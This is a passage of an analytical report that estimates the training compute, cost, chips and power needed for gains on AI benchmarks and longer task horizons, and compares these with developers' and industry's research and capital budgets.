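
In theory, the minimum is much lower. Improving performance by a factor of k takes at least k² times the data. In the very large networks that Thompson and colleagues considered, the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows by at least k² × k², or k⁴. Halving the error could therefore take as little as 16 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues took the gap between the fourth and ninth powers as a sign that researchers might still find much more efficient methods.

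The best ImageNet model at the time had an error rate of 11.5% and had cost about $1 million to train. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5% would take 10^28 FLOP and cost $100 billion. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), a magazine version of the work, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues noted that the error rate would fall to 5% by 2025 if recent progress continued.

The $100 billion projection is based on a 100,000-fold increase in compute, which matches an exponent of about 14 rather than nine. Going from 11.5% to 5% improves performance 2.3-fold, so an exponent of nine would mean about 1,800 times the compute (2.3^9) and a cost near $2 billion. Thompson and colleagues found the higher exponent in a second analysis, based on the hardware used and the training time. They also fitted an exponential curve that matched the data about as well. On that curve, reaching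 5% would cost $10^19, a hundred million times the $100 billion projection.

No known training run has reached 10^28 FLOP. The largest, for the language model Grok 4, used about a twentieth of that. Because the largest training budgets went to language models rather than image classifiers, spending since 2020 is not a clean test of the ImageNet curve. Thompson and colleagues expected researchers to find more efficient methods or give up on the problem rather than pay these prices.

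Such a price can quickly become outdated. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to their regression, they found that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. Over six years, the gain would be 100-fold, which would reduce the compute required from 10^28 FLOP to 10^26. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, the $100 billion model of 2020 would then cost about $139 million in 2026. Better algorithms account for a factor of 100 in that drop, and cheaper computation for a factor of about 7. The 2026 estimate is too low if, as they suspected, algorithmic gains help ordinary models more than the best ones.

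### Training runs as expensive as the US economy

Other forecasts extrapolated the growth in training budgets without considering benchmarks. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) extended a trend in which the compute used for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months. At Google's cloud prices, the model predicted for the end of 2021 would cost over $450 million. By June 2026, a model on the same trend would cost more than the annual output of the United States.

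Cheaper chips would barely change that date. The crossing would come in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two. At this growth rate, halving the price of compute would delay the crossing by only 3.4 months.

Lohn and Musser gave this as a reason to expect the trend to break within two or three years, and it did. If the trend had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, 10,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Training costs were projected to reach $450 million by the end of 2021, but known costs did not reach that level until 2025.

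In 2023, Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, made the same extrapolation with slower growth. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports his warning that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could theoretically exceed US output around the mid-2030s. Heim added that a model would need very good capabilities to justify spending even 1% of output on a single run. The article also gives Epoch AI's median projection of $140 billion for the most expensive run by 2030, which Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called "a naive extrapolation".

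These dates are still years away, but we can already check the growth rates they depend on. The table starts every line at $100 million in 2023 and shows how quickly small differences in the growth rate add up.

| Yearly growth in the cost of a run | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | $3.2 billion | $320 billion | $100 trillion |
| 3-fold | $2.7 billion | $220 billion | $53 trillion |
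| 2.5-fold | $1.6 billion | $61 billion | $6 trillion |
| 2-fold | $0.8 billion | $13 billion | $0.4 trillion |

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) is the source of the 3.2-fold rate. It found that training costs grew by half an order of magnitude a year across 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022. Sevilla's rate in 2024 was about threefold. At that rate, the cost of a run would pass $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy, around 2034 or 2035, which matches Heim's date. At the twofold rate that Poleg found between GPT-4 and July 2026, the cost would reach that level in about 2041.

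The faster lines look too high so far, since the most expensive known runs cost $400 million to $500 million, less than every figure in the 2026 column. A shorter-range forecast was also too high. Meyer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025.

The 2.5-fold line reproduces the projection in Martens (2024), *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper from Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute. Martens applied the growth rate found by Cottier and colleagues and projected a cost of $60 billion per model by 2030 and nearly $6 trillion by 2035, though he called the 2035 figure implausible. He also projected that the cost of the computing infrastructure behind a model would rise from about $800 million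 for GPT-4 to $500 billion by 2030, which comes to $2.5 trillion for five competing firms.

Martens describes the $2.5 trillion as 7% of world output in 2030. By his figures, world output would be $143 trillion, so the share is 1.7%. The 7% is the share of world investment, which he puts at $36 trillion. His figure for 2035, $250 trillion, is 160% of world output, so that percentage can't be compared with the 7%.

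He then asked how much spending the economy could repay. If AI raises productivity by 3% in the 90% of the economy outside the digital sector, total output rises by 2.7%. If AI firms captured all of that gain, it would take a $37 trillion economy to repay a $1 trillion investment. If they captured half, it would take about $74 trillion, roughly the combined output of the advanced economies. Martens therefore treats $1 trillion as a plausible choke point. But he compares the whole investment with a single year's gain. If the higher productivity lasted five years, the same economy could repay about five times as much, before allowing for interest and hardware that wears out.

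Total spending on hardware has kept pace with these projections better than the cost of single runs has. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI has over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. In Martens's projection, the infrastructure behind one model would not reach $15 billion until early 2027. The two measures differ because OpenAI also uses its compute to serve customers and run experiments. A developer can therefore keep buying chips rapidly while the cost of its largest run grows much more slowly.

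Scaling may hit a physical limit before a financial one. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build the hardware. At its current growth rate, OpenAI would reach a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these delays would push that to about 2035. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts the financial limit at around 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

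### Ten million billion billion operations for MMLU-Pro

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, published in December 2025, Shukla estimates that scoring 90% on MMLU-Pro requires about 10^10 PFLOP (10^25 floating-point operations) of training compute, and calls the implications "sobering". This is an ordinary amount of compute for a large model. GPT-4 used about twice as much in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times as much in 2024.

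At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. Shukla estimates that a score of 95% would take 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $78 million. Both amounts are well within the budgets of large developers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a 2025 model, has scored 90.1%, but Google has not disclosed the model's training compute, so the score doesn't confirm the compute estimate.

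The curve is poorly supported. Shukla based it on two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25, without giving a source for either figure. If Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, the six-times rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times Shukla's figure. Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude 4.1. The curve also reaches the 90% threshold at almost exactly the compute Shukla assigned to Claude 4.1, so the forecast largely repeats that figure.

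Shukla then set the shape of the curve with an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues, treating it as the exponent for compute. In their formula, it is the exponent for the number of parameters. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the exponent for compute is about 0.15. A tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor with that exponent, compared with 54% at 0.34. The larger exponent makes the curve rise and flatten too quickly, which exaggerates the wall that the title describes.

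Part of the flattening comes from the percentage scale. Shukla's curve levels off near 95%, so it leaves at most five points to gain above 90%, however much a developer spends. On HumanEval, the rise from GPT-4's 67.0% on the full test to the later record of 99.4% cut failures about 55-fold, but a forecast in points per dollar would show only a modest gain of 32 points.

Errors in a benchmark can also make the last percentage points meaningless. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the top score was 97% in September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on it in February. In an audit of tasks that models often failed, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A curve fitted to such scores would estimate the cost of passing those tests, even though a model could fail them with a correct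 program.

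## Implied budgets compared with research spending

The most expensive known training run, xAI's Grok 4, cost about $500 million. Multiplying that amount by the compute multiple needed to double a benchmark score gives the cost of the doubling for a developer that starts from a run of this size and pays today's price for compute. The prices below come from this calculation, and none of the studies that the multiples come from published them.

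The last column adds experiments, failed runs and other research. It assumes the final run is 10 to 25% of the total, close to the range Denain and Wu found.

| Gain and fit | Compute | Final run | All research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting run) | 1× | $0.5 billion | $2–5 billion |
| Time horizon doubled, all models | 2.7× | $1.4 billion | $5–14 billion |
| Time horizon doubled, four GPT models | 3.9× | $2 billion | $8–20 billion |
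| MMLU-Pro from 20% to 40%, all models | 17× | $8.5 billion | $34–85 billion |
| MMLU-Pro from 40% to 80%, all models | 185× | $93 billion | $370–930 billion |
| GPQA Diamond from 40% to 80%, 12 points per tenfold | 2,150× | $1.1 trillion | $4.3–11 trillion |

The prices of the last three gains apply to a new benchmark on which a $500 million model scores 20% or 40%, and on which scores rise with compute as they did on the two existing tests. Nobody would pay for these gains on the existing tests today, because current models already score far too high on both.

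The prices are also very uncertain. The confidence interval around the 17-fold multiple is 7 to about 240, so the final run could cost between $3.5 billion and $120 billion. The trillion-dollar figure comes partly from using raw GPQA scores. With scores corrected for guessing, going from 40% to 80% on the same line takes 316 times the compute and costs $158 billion.

For the MMLU-Pro gains, the last column is closer to an upper limit, because the extra research would also improve methods.

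### What developers and industry spend

Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale give the most detailed recent accounts of an AI developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion on revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026. Compute and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion of those expenses, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. That is about $39 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to You's figures.

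Anthropic's compute bill covers both research and serving customers. The trade publication R&D World puts the company's research and development expense at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. Sacra's figures imply a total compute bill of $8.9 billion for the same period. Even if Anthropic had used all of that compute for research, at least $0.8 billion of its research expense must have gone to other things, such as salaries.

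Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute to answer customers' requests, a split of about 60 to 40. The same split today would put its research compute at about $24 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because customers probably use a larger share of its compute than before. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute bill was only 4.3 times as high.

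OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A 60% share for research would be $30 billion.

The largest technology companies have research budgets of a similar size, although these cover all their products. Alphabet reported $49 billion of research and development expense for 2024, Meta reported $44 billion, and Microsoft reported $32 billion for the year to June 2025. Amazon's nearest equivalent, "technology and infrastructure", was $89 billion in 2024, but that includes the cost of running some of its infrastructure. Amazon plans capital spending of $200 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges*.

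Few companies in other industries spend this much on research. Merck spent the most in the drug industry in 2025, at $15.8 billion, followed by Johnson & Johnson at $14.7 billion, according to IntuitionLabs. A single $8.5 billion training run would cost more than half of what Merck spent.

US businesses spent $692 billion on research and development in 2022, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The world's 2,000 largest corporate investors in research spent about €1.26 trillion on it in 2023, according to the EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which would be almost 1% of world output.

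| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research and development expense | First half of 2026 | $9.7 billion |
| Anthropic, all compute and infrastructure | Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | $39 billion |
| OpenAI, all compute | 2026, planned | $50 billion |
| Alphabet, research and development expense | 2024 | $49 billion |
| Amazon, capital spending | 2026, planned | $200 billion |
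| US businesses, research and development | 2022 | $692 billion |
| AI capital spending, worldwide | 2026, annual rate | about $1 trillion |
| 2,000 largest corporate research investors | 2023 | €1.26 trillion |

### Choosing a fair comparison

A single developer has to pay for a training run, so the fairest comparison is with the compute that one company could devote to research in a year. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that is roughly $25 billion to $30 billion. Industry totals are useful mainly for ruling out implied budgets, because companies don't pool their research spending and most of the $692 billion that US businesses spend on research goes to work unrelated to AI.

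A developer's total compute bill can overstate how much compute it could move into research. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control this capacity and so may be unable to reassign it to research. Anthropic and OpenAI also account for these sales differently. Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Part of Anthropic's bill therefore has no counterpart in OpenAI's figures for those years.

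Capital spending is harder to compare with the price of a run, because a company can use a chip it buys for years, while the price of a run covers only the weeks or months that the run occupies the chip. Based on the hardware costs used for Grok 4, an H100 costs about $52,000, including its share of servers and networking. A 90-day run costing $8.5 billion at $2 per chip-hour needs about 2 million of these chips, which would cost $102 billion to buy. A company that already owns the chips, or can rent them, pays the $8.5 billion. If the chips don't exist yet, someone has to spend the $102 billion before the run can start.

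*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is almost ten times the $93 billion price of the 185-fold run, but the commitments extend to 2045. Sacra's breakdown puts only $69.8 billion of them in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic will also need much of this capacity for its customers.

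### Which gains fit which budget

A leading developer could afford one doubling of the time horizon under either estimate. The final run would cost $1.4 billion or $2 billion, and the research around it would bring the total to between $5 billion and $20 billion. A project at the top of that range would use most of the research compute of a company like Anthropic.

The 17-fold run would cost $8.5 billion, or about a third of a $25 billion research budget. Scaling up the surrounding research in proportion would raise the total cost to between $34 billion and $85 billion. OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026 would cover the lower figure but not the higher one.

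At $93 billion, the 185-fold run would cost more than either developer spends on all its compute. A company with Amazon's capital budget could in principle pay for the run, but it would have to cut its other investment by nearly half. Including research spending in proportion to the run, the total would be $370 billion to $930 billion, comparable to what US businesses spend on all research or to the world's capital spending on AI.

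The 2,150-fold run alone would cost more than either of those totals. With the surrounding research included, the cost would be at least three times what the world's 2,000 largest corporate research investors spend in a year.

Successive doublings use up a budget quickly because each one multiplies the cost again. If the first run costs P, each doubling needs a multiple of M and the budget is B, the number of doublings is:

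doublings = ln(B / P) / ln(M), rounded down

In the table below, P is $0.5 billion for the final run alone and $2 billion to $5 billion with research.

| Yearly budget | 2.7×, final run only | 2.7×, with research | 3.9×, final run only | 3.9×, with research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion (one developer's research compute) | 3 | 1–2 | 2 | 1 |
| $50 billion (OpenAI's compute) | 4 | 2–3 | 3 | 1–2 |
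| $200 billion (Amazon's capital spending) | 6 | 3–4 | 4 | 2–3 |
| $692 billion (US business research) | 7 | 4–5 | 5 | 3–4 |
| $1 trillion (world AI capital spending) | 7 | 5–6 | 5 | 3–4 |

Raising the budget 40-fold, from $25 billion to $1 trillion, adds only three or four doublings. The choice between the full-sample and GPT-only multiples matters little for the first doubling but much more for a large budget. With $1 trillion and no surrounding research, the horizon would become 128 times as long using the full-sample multiple and 32 times as long using the GPT-only multiple.

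The budgets run out sooner for benchmark scores. Raising an MMLU-Pro score from 20% to 80%, or doubling it twice, takes more than 3,000 times the compute, and the final run would cost about $1.6 trillion. None of the budgets in the table would cover both doublings.

The paired estimates from the growth-model appendix differ more widely, and in the opposite direction. From a starting cost of $500 million, the frontier multiple of 78 gives a $39 billion run and the full-sample multiple of 50,535 gives a $25 trillion run. OpenAI's 2026 compute budget could cover the $39 billion run, while the $25 trillion run would cost most of the yearly output of the United States. The problems with that data make both prices weak evidence, but the gap shows that the choice of sample can determine whether a doubling looks affordable.

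In You's analysis, Anthropic's compute spending has quadrupled each year and OpenAI's has tripled. A developer that keeps quadrupling its spending can afford 1.4 more doublings of the horizon a year if each doubling requires 2.7 times the spending, or one more if it requires 3.9 times.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

A price that no company can pay today may become ordinary within a few years. If the compute bought per dollar grows by a factor of h each year and methods become a times as efficient, the price of a fixed gain after t years is:

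cost = P × M / (h × a)^t

The next table gives the number of years until the final run costs $500 million again. It omits the two time-horizon multiples, which already include gains from better methods. The GPQA slope probably includes some of these gains too, so its figures may be somewhat optimistic.

| Compute multiple | Chips 1.49× a year, methods 3× | Chips 1.3×, methods 3× | No change in chip prices, methods 3× | Chips 1.49×, methods 9× |
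|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17× | 1.9 years | 2.1 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 185× | 3.5 years | 3.8 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 2,150× | 5.1 years | 5.6 years | 7.0 years | 3.0 years |

The 1.49 is Epoch AI's estimate for recent years, and the 1.3 is the longer-run improvement in its May 2026 article. Chip prices make only a modest difference here because methods improve much faster. Even if chips didn't improve, a threefold improvement in methods each year would bring the cost of the 185-fold gain down to $500 million in under five years. The very high prices therefore apply to a developer that wants the gain immediately and gets it from scale alone.

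These waits assume that developers keep paying for the experiments behind better methods, which the final-run prices leave out.

Chip rents may also rise. They rose in early 2026, and Epoch AI considered purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A run that used a substantial part of the world's chips would probably push prices up further. The $2 per chip-hour assumed in all these calculations would then be too low, especially for the largest runs.

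### Chips, power and time

These runs can also be judged by their physical size, which does not depend on a budget. At $2 an hour, $500 million buys 250 million H100-hours. The table below spreads each run over 90 days and assumes 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. That ratio is implied by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

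| Compute multiple | H100s for 90 days | Power | Cost of buying the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 116,000 | 0.13 GW | $6 billion |
| 2.7× | 313,000 | 0.35 GW | $16 billion |
| 3.9× | 451,000 | 0.5 GW | $23 billion |
| 17× | 2.0 million | 2.2 GW | $102 billion |
| 185× | 21 million | 24 GW | $1.1 trillion |
| 2,150× | 249 million | 278 GW | $13 trillion |

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that 12 million to 16 million of these were running, depending on how long installation takes. A 90-day run at 185 times the starting size would have needed more AI chips than there were in the world. One at 2,150 times the starting size would have needed at least 15 times as many chips as were running.

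These limits are tighter than the financial ones. The 17-fold run would cost a third of what a leading developer spends on research compute in a year, but finishing it in 90 days would have required more chips than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even with all its chips and none left to serve customers, OpenAI could have supported only two doublings of the time horizon if each doubling multiplies the compute needed by 2.7, or just short of two if it multiplies it by 3.9.

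Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year and would reach about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 at that pace. Running nearly all of them for 90 days could support five doublings at 2.7 or four at 3.9. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so any given amount of compute will need less power.

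A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. A run largely keeps the methods and hardware it starts with, so a long run finishes with outdated ones. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting L years earlier gives it L years of computation, but at the efficiency available on the starting date. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, the effective compute is:

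effective compute ∝ L × e^(−g × L)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.49-fold, g is ln(3 × 1.49), or about 1.5, so the best length is about eight months. A longer run would produce a worse model than a shorter one that started later. Over eight months, the 17-fold run needs about 730,000 H100s and the 185-fold run about 8 million. Even on the higher estimate of how many AI chips were running at the end of 2025, 8 million is still half of them.

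Developers can get chips faster by paying more. Rijo reports that Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to a $2 billion charge for matching donations and $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. The short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's compute bill, and Anthropic said it cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts.

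Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly enough to complete the 2.7-fold run in 90 days. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per chip-hour, and the run would cost $3.9 billion instead of $1.4 billion. The true hourly price is lower because the payment also covers chips at the second site.

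Long-term contracts also carry a supply risk. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic with compute and compete with it. Anthropic's prospectus warned that these suppliers could put their own needs first. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. That is about twice the payments due in the following year, so getting chips on time may constrain Anthropic as much as paying for them.

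### What a slowdown would delay

Leading developers' compute has grown faster than the chip industry's output, partly because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two developers that together start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total supply.

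Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth at that point would require capital spending to more than double each year, even after allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual doubling would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current US output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. Even without that acceleration, it expects progress to continue, because constant spending would still add to the stock of chips for years.

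Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay longer time horizons. They took OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and converted it into FLOP, assuming that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its past pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under their model, the time horizon's growth slows in the same proportion.

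On the old trend, AI would reach 50% reliability in 2029 on tasks that take a person one month. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on these tasks by seven years.

More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they require fall in the slow period. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later on the old trend would take two years, and one due three years later would take six. Horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than at 50%, so reaching the same horizon at 80% takes at least two more doublings, all at the slower pace.

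The delays grow if extra compute becomes less productive at larger scales, as the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggest. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. They regard their main results as a lower bound if returns diminish this way.

Faster recent progress weakens the case for a four-year delay on one-month tasks. The 2029 date assumes horizons double every seven months. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, and a working month of about 167 hours is 6.5 doublings longer. At METR's later estimate of 131 days per doubling for models since 2023, models would reach a one-month horizon around August 2027, before the slowdown in compute growth that OpenAI forecasts. The slowdown would then mostly delay longer tasks and higher reliability. But some of METR's measured acceleration came from a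 change in its tasks, so 2027 may be too early.

The milestones would also arrive sooner than Whitfill and colleagues project if AI systems did enough of the research to keep methods improving after spending growth slows.
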